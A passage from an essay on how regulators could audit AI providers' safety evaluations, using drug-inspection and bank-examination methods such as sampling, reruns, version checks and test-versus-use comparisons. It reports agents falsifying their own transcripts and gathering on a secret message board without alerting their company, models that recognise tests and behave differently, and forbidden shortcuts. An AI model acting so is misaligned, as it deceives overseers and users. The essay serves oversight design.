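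These outsiders know less than a loan servicer does. A cloud company can usually tell how much computing a customer used but not what it was for. It may also not be neutral, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all invested heavily in AI developers that rent their machines. If a provider runs its own data centres, the regulator may have no outsider to ask except the electricity company, whose meter readings would show only the largest jobs.

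### Records that could not be true

Someone who fakes the record of a batch of tablets also has to fake the records of ingredients, working hours and machine time. Drug inspectors look for a record that the forger forgot to fake. They take the amount of an ingredient that the plant received, subtract what is still in the store and what staff threw away, and check whether the rest matches the amount used according to the batch records. They can also check whether staff hours and instrument use match the batch records. The figures below are invented.

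| Batch or test record | Other record | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 50 batches, each containing 10 kg of the active ingredient | Deliveries of 500 kg, with 60 kg still in the store | The plant used 440 kg, enough for 44 batches |
| An analyst weighed a sample at 7.40 p.m. | The door log has the analyst leaving at 6.05 p.m. | Someone else weighed it, or nobody did |
| One instrument ran 80 tests in a day | Each test takes 25 minutes | A day has room for 57 |

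None of these conflicts proves fraud. The plant may have a second store, a colleague may have held the door open, and clocks are often wrong. An inspector who finds a conflict can look for a third record to settle it. If the analyst was in the laboratory at 7.40, the balance should have stored a weight at that time.

Computing power sets a similar limit on how many AI evaluations a provider can run. Suppose a provider reports 10,000 test runs in one week, with the model writing 2 million tokens (words or fragments of words) in each. A machine that produces 5,000 tokens a second would take about 46 days to write all 20 billion, so the provider would have needed at least seven such machines. If its records show only two machines assigned to testing that week, it would have to explain the discrepancy. Machines differ a lot in speed, so this check would catch only large fabrications.

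The same arithmetic can be used to check human reviewers' records. If a reviewer signed that they had read 60 transcripts of 30,000 words each in an afternoon, they would have had to read 1.8 million words, which takes 120 hours at 250 words a minute. They may have skimmed the transcripts or had another model summarise them, and they should have recorded which.

### Tests that the laboratory left out

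A drug laboratory that retests a bad batch until it passes can create a false record without inventing any data. It can run the early tests unofficially, report only the pass, and leave the failures in an undisclosed folder.

FDA inspectors look for these tests in the software that controls the laboratory's chromatographs. The work is fairly methodical:

1. They ask for a list of every data file on the system, including files outside the official folders. Names such as "trial", "test" or "misc" attract attention.
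2. They sort the files by time and compare them with the results the company reported. Three traces from the same batch an hour before the official run need an explanation.
3. They read the audit trail for deletions, abandoned runs, changes to the clock, and periods when someone switched the trail off.
4. They compare the software's count of tests with other traces of the work, such as the instrument's own log and the weights stored by the balance.
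5. They open the unreported traces with the analyst present and ask what each one was for.

A forger who deletes a file may still be caught, because the audit trail may keep the file's name and the time of deletion, and a backup may hold the whole file. Some unreported runs are innocent, since analysts have to warm up an instrument and check it with a known substance. Inspectors therefore need to find out whether an unreported run contained a sample from a real batch.

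In 2005, FDA inspectors compared the electronic data and paper records of Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey. They found that analysts had turned failing results into passing ones, for instance by swapping samples or changing the recorded weights. Earlier inspections had not uncovered this. The company had already recalled all its drugs, and it soon went bankrupt.

At a model provider, the inspector would begin with gaps in the numbering of evaluation runs. If the log goes from run 211 to run 220, the records of the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, should show whether eight jobs in between used the same model and questions. If the machines crashed, the provider should be able to produce eight short entries recording the crashes, and the scheduler's records should show that the jobs stopped early.

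AI researchers run informal tests constantly, and regulators should not try to stop them. Treating every experiment like an official drug test would slow safety research as much as other work. A sensible rule might cover only runs that use an official test set on a model the company is considering for release or wide internal use. Engineers could still try out ideas freely, but they could not secretly practice on the official test.

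False records may come from the model as well as from a provider's staff. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that some agents falsified parts of their own transcripts in the 2026 OpenAI incident.

### Blood results that matched too well

A company usually has to show that a generic drug behaves in the body like the original before selling it. In a typical trial, each volunteer takes both drugs at different times. Staff draw blood perhaps 15 or 20 times after each dose, and a laboratory measures the drug's concentration in each sample. The results form a curve that rises as the body absorbs the drug and falls as the body clears it. The generic normally passes if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic's average exposure to the original's lies between 80% and 125%.

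A laboratory whose trial is failing can cheat by swapping blood samples. If it labels some of the blood from someone who took the original drug as coming from someone who took the generic, the two drugs will look almost identical.

FDA inspectors found evidence of such swaps at Semler Research, a contract laboratory in Bangalore, in the autumn of 2015. Their written observations, quoted by the inspection-data company Redica Systems, describe a spreadsheet on Semler's server about replacing samples from subject 10, who had taken the original drug, with samples from subject 41, who had taken the generic. The FDA later asked Semler how several studies could each contain "multiple instances of overlapping subject sample concentrations". In April 2016 the agency told drug companies that they would have to repeat the studies Semler had done for them (FDA, 2016).

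According to Citeline's *The Case Of The Suspect Spreadsheet*, Semler sued for about $50 million in damages, blaming the spreadsheet on a "rogue employee" and saying that no false data had ever reached the FDA.

Citeline's *More Than 100 Applications Lost Equivalence Rating Thanks To Allegedly Falsified Data* reports that the FDA has since stopped accepting studies from two other contract laboratories. In December 2023 the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending more than 400 generic medicines tested by Synapse Labs in Pune, after Spanish inspectors found irregularities in its study data.

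Regulators can search for copied curves by comparing volunteers in pairs. In this invented example, the numbers are drug concentrations in the blood.

| Hours after dose | Volunteer A | Volunteer B | B ÷ A | Volunteer C | C ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.4 | 1.03 | 5.0 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 48.0 | 47.0 | 0.98 | 31.0 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 60.0 | 61.4 | 1.02 | 66.0 | 1.10 |
| 8 | 35.0 | 34.2 | 0.98 | 52.0 | 1.49 |
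| 12 | 14.0 | 14.3 | 1.02 | 25.0 | 1.79 |

A and C look like two different people. C absorbs the drug more slowly, so the ratio between them rises steadily. The ratio between A and B hardly changes, as would happen if a laboratory measured the same person's blood twice. Software can calculate these ratios for every pair in a trial and flag the pairs where they vary least. It should look for a steady ratio rather than one close to 1, because a forger might dilute the copied samples. Diluting them all by a fifth would give a ratio of about 0.8 at every hour.

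Another warning sign is results that improve partway through a trial. The FDA was concerned about this in a study of rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. *Reanalysis of Plasma Samples Collected from a CRO Reveals Possible Patterns* (2025) explains the suspicion that someone had substituted or manipulated the later volunteers' samples to rescue a failing study. The blood plasma still existed, so the researchers could investigate by having it measured again.

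False alarms are a considerable danger because a trial contains so many pairs of curves. With 40 volunteers and two curves each, there are 80 curves and 3,120 pairs of curves from different people. If one genuine pair in 1,000 looks suspiciously alike, a genuine trial will produce about three matches. A regulator that screened 100 genuine trials would find about 300 matches and could wrongly accuse every laboratory involved.

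A match is therefore a reason to look further. Regulators can reduce false alarms by first running the software on trials they trust, to learn how many matches to expect for that kind of drug. They can also check whether the matches tend to help the drug pass, since coincidences should hurt it about as often as they help. Then they need physical evidence, such as Semler's spreadsheet or the stored plasma.

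Regulators can run some easy checks of this kind on AI evaluations. If a provider says that a model gave dangerous answers to 2.3% of 200 questions, the figure can't be right as stated, because 2.3% of 200 is 4.6 answers. The provider may have left out some questions or averaged several runs, but it should say so. Regulators could also search for identical passages in transcripts that supposedly came from different models.

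Results can be too regular as well. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of failing each of 200 questions, independently. It will average 20 failures, but the total will usually vary by about four between runs. The chance of getting exactly 20 failures in each of five runs is less than one in 100,000. But such results could still be genuine if the provider used a setting that makes the model give the same answer every time, or if the model always fails the same 20 questions. An inspector should check the settings and the answers before accusing anyone.

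### The executive who knew where to look

Ranbaxy was India's largest maker of generic drugs. In 2004 Dinesh Thakur, who managed its research information, began checking the data behind its applications to regulators around the world, and his team found that much of it was false or missing. He told the company first. In a statement quoted in the Associated Press' *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty* (2013), he said he had to alert the authorities when the company "failed to correct the problems". He contacted the FDA in 2005 and filed a whistleblower lawsuit in 2007.

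One of Ranbaxy's eventual admissions shows why inside knowledge was so useful. Drug companies test stored samples every few months to see whether the medicine keeps its strength. Ranbaxy gave the FDA plausible test dates at the proper intervals, but it had done some of the tests on the same day or within a few days of each other. An inspector could have exposed the false dates by checking when the laboratory's instruments created the files, but would have needed a reason to pick those tests out of thousands.

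The FDA banned about 30 of Ranbaxy's drugs in 2008 over manufacturing problems and accused the company of falsifying data in 2009, Business Standard reported. On 13 May 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felony counts, three over drugs that did not meet specifications and four over false statements, according to Down To Earth's *Ranbaxy to pay $500 million to settle cases in US*. The HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013) lists $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million for civil claims. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty* reports that the civil settlement established no liability beyond what the company had admitted in its plea.

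Thakur received $48.6 million. Eban (2013) reported in *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling 'adulterated drugs'* that his lawsuit had been under seal until the day of the plea. The plea came nearly eight years after he first wrote to the FDA. An AI provider replaces its models every few months, so an investigation that slow would end long after everyone had stopped using the model.

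Insiders have also exposed false records that routine inspections had missed. According to Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*, FDA agent Patrick Stone went to a Cetero Research laboratory in Houston in May 2010 because a former employee said the company had tampered with records. Stone had visited the laboratory many times over the previous decade. In 2011 the FDA announced that years of Cetero's studies were potentially worthless.

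An informant can be mistaken or have a grudge, so a regulator should use a tip to decide which record to examine and then test that record by other means. This also protects the informant, because the case no longer depends on one person's word.

People who work with AI model providers can now securely report possible violations of the AI Act through the AI Office's whistleblower tool, and the European Commission promises to treat their reports as confidential. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the Act from retaliation. A useful report would be specific. Officials could check a claim like "someone deleted runs 212 to 219 on 14 May" right away, but could do little with "the company is careless about safety".

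Many of the people with the best information work in California, and European law could do little for an engineer dismissed there. California's SB 53 protects only those whistleblowers who are employed to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone on another team who noticed a deleted test would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Europe also offers whistleblowers no reward. Thakur was paid under a law against defrauding the US government, which had bought Ranbaxy's drugs through its health programmes.

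AI agents have so far been poor informants. Axios reports that roughly 1,200 agents joined the secret message board in the OpenAI incident, and that a handful considered alerting the company but none did.

### How many records to check

Without a tip, an examiner usually has to draw a sample. Suppose a share *p* of the records is false and the examiner picks *n* of them at random. Each pick has a chance of 1 − *p* of being genuine, so the chance that all of them are genuine is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of drawing at least one false record is therefore:

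1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share of records that are false | Records needed for a 95% chance of drawing one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Dividing 3 by the share of false records gives roughly the number of records an examiner must sample at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one false one. The size of the archive hardly matters, provided that the sample is a small part of it. If 1% of the records are false, the examiner needs about 299 whether the firm has 100,000 or 100 million. Rare fraud therefore takes a much larger sample to find than widespread fraud. This is a problem for AI, where a single hidden run might be the important one.

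The formula gives the chance of drawing a false record, but the checker must also recognise it as false. About half of Keystone's assets were false. If about half of its loans by number were false too, a random sample of five would have included at least one false loan 97% of the time, but the loan file would have looked perfect. If a checker recognises only half of the false records they see, the required sample size of 299 in the table doubles to 598, and if they recognise none, no sample is large enough.

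This is a serious problem with transcripts, which are too long and too numerous for people to read in full. Investigators at OpenAI used AI agents to help, but the agents sometimes missed evidence or were confidently wrong, according to Axios. A regulator could measure the problem by falsifying some transcripts itself and slipping them into the pile. If the reader, human or machine, caught 14 out of 20, the regulator would know roughly how much to enlarge the sample.

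The formula also fails if the firm chooses the sample. A provider asked for 299 transcripts could hand over 299 genuine ones, and the examiner would learn nothing about the rest. More subtly, the provider could let the examiner choose freely from a list that omits the bad runs. The EU code of practice asks for five samples per evaluation, which is also a weak check for fraud. Even if chosen at random, five samples have only about a 5% chance of including a false record when 1% of records are false.

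The provider should therefore commit to a set of records before it knows which ones the examiner wants. It could hand over a complete numbered list of runs, with a fingerprint of each transcript to expose any later change. The examiner would then draw random numbers and ask for those files the same day. The examiner could also check the list against the scheduler's records for missing runs. If false records are likely to be concentrated in certain tests, such as those of whether a model helps with biological weapons, the examiner should draw a separate sample from those tests.

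### Rerunning what the model wrote

A provider that has kept a model's exact weights can check a logged answer by giving the model the same question and comparing its new answer with the logged one. This is close to remaking last year's batch to see whether the record was right, which a factory cannot do. The stored blood plasma in the rivaroxaban study served much the same purpose as the saved weights.

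The examiner would pick log entries at random and have the provider load the model version whose fingerprint is recorded in each one. The rerun would use the same instructions, settings and seed, a number that fixes the random choices a model makes when generating text.

The new answer may not match word for word even if the log is accurate. Tiny rounding differences between machines can change one word, which may change everything after it. A better test is to feed the logged answer back to the model one token at a time and measure how likely the model was to write each next token. Almost all the tokens in a genuine answer should be likely ones. If someone edited the answer, or a different model wrote it, it will usually contain more unlikely ones.

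The examiner can also compare totals. Suppose the log contains 60 refusals to 200 dangerous questions, but when the examiner reruns the questions, the model refuses only about 2% of the time. At that rate, the log should contain about four refusals, and chance cannot plausibly explain the other 56. The provider may have changed the model's instructions without recording it, or someone may have rewritten the log.

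Rerunning works less well for agents. An agent's transcript includes material from outside, such as web pages and replies from other computers, which may have changed or disappeared. The examiner can feed the stored material back to the model and check whether its responses match the transcript. This does not show that the stored material was real, so the examiner also needs the network logs.

A rerun also cannot reveal what the provider left out. A provider that tested a model 20 times and logged only the best attempt would pass, because the model did produce those answers. To find the other 19 attempts, the examiner has to check the numbering for gaps and review the cloud company's bills.

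## Testing the model as well as the paperwork

A provider's log may accurately describe a test that missed how the model behaves in ordinary use. Drug regulators and bank examiners also find accurate records of poor work, so they test some medicines and assess some loans themselves. An AI regulator could do the same with models, although a model, unlike a tablet, can behave differently when it is being tested.

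### Tablets, loans and banks' own models

FDA inspectors who take samples at a plant must leave a receipt, and the company can ask for part of the sample to run its own test and dispute the result. In Europe, a network of official laboratories tests medicines independently of their manufacturers. Vaccines are checked more closely because they come from living material and vary more between batches. EU countries can require an official laboratory to test every batch before it goes on sale, and the FDA can demand samples of any batch along with the company's own results. If the company reports a strength of 98% and the official laboratory measures 91%, someone has made a mistake or lied, and the regulator knows which batch to investigate.

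A test also has to be able to detect the problem. In early 2008, American patients had severe and sometimes fatal reactions to heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Someone in the Chinese supply chain had apparently adulterated it with a cheap substance that behaves enough like heparin to pass the standard tests. FDA scientists and academic researchers identified the substance only when they examined its molecular structure with more sensitive equipment.

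Bank examiners re-rate loans by reading the file, judging how likely the borrower is to repay, and giving the loan a grade. A loan that passes is healthy, a "substandard" one has weaknesses that endanger repayment, and the worst grade, "loss", means the bank should stop counting the loan as an asset. Suppose examiners re-rate 100 loans that the bank called healthy and mark 15 substandard. They would probably read more files, rely less on the bank's own grades, and want it to set aside more money for losses. They could not assume that 15% of all the loans the bank called healthy were substandard, because examiners usually pick the largest and riskiest loans to read.

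Many of a bank's figures come from statistical models, such as one that predicts how many borrowers will default. Examiners cannot rebuild all of these models, so they mostly review how the bank validates them. Under 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the OCC, people who did not build a model should check whether its theory and data make sense, monitor how the bank uses it, and compare its predictions with what happened. If a model predicted that 2% of a group of borrowers would default and 5% did, the bank has to find out why.

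Reviewing a validation is quicker than testing the model, but the examiner may rely on somebody else's mistake. In January 2012, the JPMorgan office behind the London Whale losses adopted a new risk model that halved its reported risk. The bank's own reviewers had approved it. The bank later discovered that staff had been copying figures between spreadsheets by hand, and that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made markets look calmer than they were. An examiner who recalculated a few days' figures might have found the error.

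The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC updated the American guidance on 17 April 2026. It does not cover generative AI, which produces text or images, or agentic AI, which acts with little supervision, according to Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*. The agencies plan to ask banks for information about these systems first. Even for the models it covers, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it.

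Examiners now raise AI in every routine examination. Tolomia, relying on a Reuters report, lists questions about who can shut a system down, how people review its work, and whether it uses data without permission. A bank could answer all of these sensible questions well without anyone having tested whether the model gives sound answers. Banks are giving these systems more freedom, and JPMorgan planned to introduce agents in 2026 that could work for hours without human intervention.

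### What each level of access allows

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add a "grey-box" level between black-box and white-box access for outsiders testing AI models.

| Level | What the evaluator can use | What the evaluator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Questions and answers, and sometimes the model's written reasoning or a version without safety training | How often the model refuses, and what it can do when asked directly |
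| Grey-box | Output probabilities, some internal activations, and retraining on the evaluator's own data | Rare answers, and abilities that safety training has hidden |
| White-box | All the model's internal workings, with the ability to change them and to retrain the model in any way | Whether its internal state fits its answers, and what it does when someone alters that state |

Output probabilities can save an evaluator a great deal of work. Before writing each token, a model calculates a probability for every possible next token. Suppose an evaluator asks a model for a one-word answer on whether it would switch off a monitoring tool, and the probability of "yes" is 0.02%. An evaluator with black-box access would have to ask roughly 15,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing a single "yes", while one who can see the probabilities could read the figure after asking once. The advantage is smaller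 for long answers, which a model can word in many ways, and for models that reason at length before they reply.

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally, layer by layer, as it reads a question and writes an answer. An evaluator can look in them for patterns that accompany a particular behaviour, such as lying.

If a model does not explain how to make a toxin when asked, it may lack the information, or it may have been trained to refuse. To help find out which, an evaluator can retrain a copy to answer such questions and check whether its instructions are accurate. This test is important for any model that customers can retrain or thieves might steal, since they could retrain it the same way.

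Deeper access creates security risks. Output probabilities alone can reveal parts of a model's design, and a white-box evaluator might reconstruct some of the weights. Charnock and colleagues think these risks are manageable if the evaluator works through the provider's servers or on site.

Evaluators also need information and time. Providers should ideally tell them what was in the training data, which safeguards were on and what the providers' own tests found. METR once had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the company's internal results did not contradict METR's findings. Under the EU code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week.

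Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three packages. They suggest black-box access with basic information for a minor update, grey-box access for a big improvement in ability, and white-box access with full information when the decision to release a model depends on the result. The packages would help define the "appropriate" access that the code promises but does not explain. But the proposal is based on a review of existing research and discussions with experts, not on an experiment measuring how much each kind of access helps.

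The case for going beyond black-box access draws heavily on a 2024 paper led by Stephen Casper, who also co-wrote the 2026 paper. Casper and his colleagues argued that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of a model's possible inputs, and black-box methods have been unreliable at finding backdoors, hidden triggers that change how a model behaves.

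### How much access an audit needs

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues tested this argument with simulated audits. Each auditor was a probe, a small neural network trained for one audit task. The researchers varied how much of the model the probe could access, how much data it had and how much computing power it used, measured by its number of parameters, or adjustable values. They ran every combination 64 times.

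| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the auditor | How differently does the model treat two groups? | Did the developer pass off the answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Access | The prediction, the raw score behind it, then three internal layers | The same | The reply, its output probabilities, then activations at six depths |
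| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

Access made little difference to the fairness estimates. If a model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another, the gap is 15 percentage points. Larger probes reduced the average error in estimating such gaps by 2 to 10 points. More queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points when the probe was reasonably large. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which an auditor can estimate from enough outputs alone.

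The second task simulated a cheating developer. When the auditor asks about one applicant, the developer returns the model's output for a similar applicant who gets the opposite decision. The researchers scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means the probe always rates a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one. Probes given only the yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5, however much data and computing power they had. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the last internal layer 0.06 and the first internal layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

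Those gains bring the average to only about 0.69, partly because it includes probes with very little data. The simulated developer also made its substitutions harder to detect by choosing substitutes for whom the model's confidence was roughly the same as for the real applicant. When it ignored confidence in choosing them, the raw score alone exposed nearly every substitution.

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used transcripts from versions of Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. The models were told either to answer true-or-false questions honestly or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if a model told to deceive gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right.

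Access to the model's layers mattered most here too, but one layer was nearly enough. The layer closest to the output added 0.13 to the score on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the layers scored 0.90. Probes with access to one layer scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

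The benefit also depended on the model. With only the text of the reply, probes scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral, the only model where deeper layers kept improving the score. An access rule that suited Gemma could therefore give an auditor of Mistral too little access.

The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new setting, where a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it would normally give, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts often made the probes worse at detecting new kinds of lies, plausibly because they learned the peculiarities of one kind. A regulator could use a detector like this to choose which transcripts to read first,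 but should not penalise anyone based on its score.

The study has important limits. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each, trained on artificial data. In both, the probes practised on more than 1,000 similar models for which the researchers knew the right answers, and no regulator has 1,000 frontier models to practise on. Some charts show the best of 64 runs, which makes the results look better than an auditor with one attempt should expect. Computing power was also a rough measure in the fairness task. With 100 queries, the probes labelled 500 and 2,000 parameters both had 5,457, because the input was too large for anything smaller.

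Goyal and colleagues also did not test retraining or access to the weights, which Charnock and colleagues value for finding dangerous abilities that a model conceals. The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem. The 2024 claim that black-box access is insufficient looks right for some questions and too broad for others. A regulator can learn a lot about how often a model refuses dangerous requests from thousands of ordinary queries, but if it suspects the provider of doctoring the answers, it has to see inside the model or send queries by a route where the provider cannot intercept them.

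### Making sure it is the right version

A provider could also pass a test by submitting a safer model than the one people use. Some makers of generic drugs made a similar substitution in the 1980s. Vitarine Pharmaceuticals had to show that its copy of Dyazide, a rival's brand-name blood pressure drug, behaved like the original. It admitted in 1989 that it had tested Dyazide in place of the copy, which guaranteed a match.

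The FDA responded by making laboratories keep some of the drug they test in such trials. For at least five years, they must store enough to repeat the standard quality tests five times. Under FDA guidance, the laboratory should choose these reserve samples at random from the company's shipment, so that the company cannot set aside special ones. An inspector can then compare the stored tablets with those on sale.

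Even an honest provider may change a model while it is being evaluated. Charnock and colleagues warn that a provider may alter a model so much during a 20-day evaluation that the results no longer apply to the version it releases.

A drug inspector can avoid a specially prepared sample by taking tablets from the warehouse or having a colleague buy them from a pharmacy. An AI regulator has several similar options:

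- It can open an ordinary customer account without telling the provider and ask the same questions as in the official test. If the tested model refused 490 out of 500 and the public product refuses 450, chance is a very unlikely explanation. With only 50 questions, refusals of 49 and 45 could easily be luck.
- It can compare output probabilities. Two copies of the same model should give almost identical probabilities for the same text, so a few dozen questions may reveal a difference that would take thousands of ordinary answers to find.
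- It can check the fingerprint of the weights that serve customers, at a moment it chooses.
- It can make the provider keep the tested model as a reserve sample, while the evaluator holds the fingerprint.

A matching fingerprint shows only that the weights are the same. A model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its tools and the filters around it, so a provider could test the model with a strict filter and sell it with a loose one. An honest provider may fail the check. It might save money by serving a compressed copy that behaves almost identically but has a different fingerprint, or by passing easy questions to a smaller model. The regulator therefore needs a list of every model and setting behind a product, and should test each important combination.

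A regulator cannot buy access to a model that only the provider's staff use. The rules that implement Article 92 of the EU AI Act allow evaluators whatever access employees have, so the AI Office could send its questions through a staff account that it picks.

A test of the final version may also come too late. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), no such test could have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees throughout development. It has a stake in this proposal, since it has been working to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the main model in the attack was an unreleased prototype.

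### Models that recognise a test

Even the right version may behave differently when it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

A model that can tell it is being tested poses a problem similar to that of an announced inspection, where a factory manager who knows the date can clean the plant and coach the staff. The model cannot prepare in advance, but it may recognize the test from clues in its content, such as a suspiciously tidy set of files or an overly convenient chance to misbehave. Testing without warning would therefore not help the regulator.

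*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives some evidence, from a small experiment, that Claude Fable 5.2 behaves better when it suspects a test, though this is not necessarily true of other models. On one task, it took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used the line that seemed most likely to show an effect, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

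Researchers at OpenAI found a gap in the other direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, looking at long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six did worse in the tests, and the gaps were largest in the models that most often misjudged what the test was for.

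Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation changed the results substantially, and a correct purpose had the opposite effect to an incorrect one. This may help to reconcile the two studies, because the line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour revealed both that there was a test and what it measured.

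Recognizing a test can make a model's results better or worse than its ordinary behavior, and the direction may differ between two models in the same test. A regulator therefore cannot correct for recognition by assuming that every model is somewhat worse than its test results. Measuring the difference for each model would be fairer.

### Comparing tests with ordinary use

Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. The equivalent check for an AI model is to examine the record of what it does for real users.

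Bank regulators have a formal version of this check for trading. Each day, a large bank calculates a loss that its trading should exceed on only one day in 100. Over 250 trading days, losses should exceed the calculated figure on two or three days. Under an international standard dating from 1996, if this happens on ten or more days, the regulator presumes the bank's model is wrong and makes the bank hold more capital. If the model were correct, this would happen in fewer than one year in 1,000.

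Comparing test results with everyday use is harder for AI because real users' questions differ from those in a test. Suppose a model refuses 97% of dangerous chemistry questions in an official test, but only 87% of apparently similar requests in a random sample from its logs. Users may have phrased their requests more cleverly, or some may have been asking about harmless homework. The public product may use a different version of the model or weaker filters, or the model may have detected that it was being tested.

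The regulator can narrow this down by putting the real requests to the model in the test environment and sending the test questions through an ordinary account. The figures are invented.

| Questions | Where the model answers | Refusals if the questions are the cause | Refusals if the setting is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Test environment | 97% | 97% |
| Real requests | Public product | 87% | 87% |
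| Real requests | Test environment | 87% | 97% |
| Test questions | Public product | 97% | 87% |

If the refusal rate changes with the questions, the official test needs harder or more realistic ones. If it changes with the setting, the regulator should compare the model versions, instructions and filters used in each. If these all match, the most likely explanation is that the model recognises the test. Real results will rarely be this clear, because several causes may operate at once and a model may recognise an obvious test question even when it comes from an ordinary account.

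OpenAI already does something like what the third row describes before it releases a model. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains that the company takes past conversations, removes identifying details and has the new model write the next reply, to preview how it may behave. For GPT-5.4, the company looked at types of misbehaviour whose rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult questions. The method is harder to apply to agents, because somebody has to recreate the files, websites and other systems that an agent would have used.

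Outside evaluators can seldom do this. OpenAI acknowledges that they generally cannot get evidence from real use because users' conversations are private. A regulator could solve much of the problem by having the comparison run on the provider's machines. The regulator would choose the conversations at random, the provider's software would remove names, and a few cleared reviewers would check the scoring. The provider would then need to release only the totals.

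Regulators can learn from records of a model's ordinary use even without access to the model. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to work out which features of an input best predict a system's decisions from those it has already made. The method needs no extra queries, while two common alternatives need 500 and 5,000 to explain a single decision. The paper applies it to several systems, including an AI filter for job applicants. A regulator with only the filter's logs might learn that the name of a university predicts rejection. It would still need to test the model to find out whether the name was the reason, since the name might just be correlated with something else in the application.

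A new model has no record of ordinary use, so before release the regulator should ask the provider to write down how often it expects each behaviour to occur, how it defines that behaviour, and how large a difference would require an explanation. Three months later, the regulator could compare those predictions with a random sample from the logs. Setting the terms in advance would prevent the provider from redefining a dangerous answer after seeing how many there were, and the regulator from treating every small difference as a failure.

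## Penalties for refusing, delaying and lying

A regulator needs the provider's cooperation for most of these tests, and a provider with something to hide may refuse. American drug law deals with this by treating a refused inspection much like a failed one. Bank regulators can fine a bank, ban its managers or take it over, but they acted too slowly with Silicon Valley Bank. Europe can now fine AI providers or take their models off the market, but it has not yet done either.

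### When hiding the truth is cheaper

Suppose a provider would lose €400 million in fines and lost sales if the regulator saw its records and found a breach. If the provider openly refuses to hand them over, the regulator knows it has refused and can punish it. Any penalty above €400 million makes handing over the records cheaper than refusing.

Lying is harder to deter because the regulator may never find out. If the provider has an even chance of getting away with forged records, and its total bill when caught is €600 million, lying costs it €300 million on average, less than the €400 million cost of telling the truth. To make lying more expensive, the bill would have to exceed €800 million, or €2 billion if the regulator catches only one lie in five.

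Companies rarely calculate this so precisely, and most managers have other reasons not to forge records. Shareholders also bear the cost of a fine, and the executive who lied may have left before the company pays it. That is one reason drug and bank regulators do not rely on fines alone.

### Drug companies that keep inspectors out

In 2012 Congress amended the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act to penalize companies that delay, deny or limit an inspection, or refuse to let inspectors in. Every drug from the plant is then legally considered adulterated, so the company may not sell it in the United States, and the FDA doesn't have to show that anything is wrong with the drugs themselves.

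FDA guidance, first issued in 2014 and revised in 2024, gives examples of each kind of conduct:

- **Delaying:** the company will not agree to an inspection date and gives no good reason, or leaves inspectors in a conference room without the documents they need. Producing requested records late can also count.
- **Denying:** managers falsely say that the plant makes no drugs, or send the staff home and tell the inspectors that there is nothing to see.
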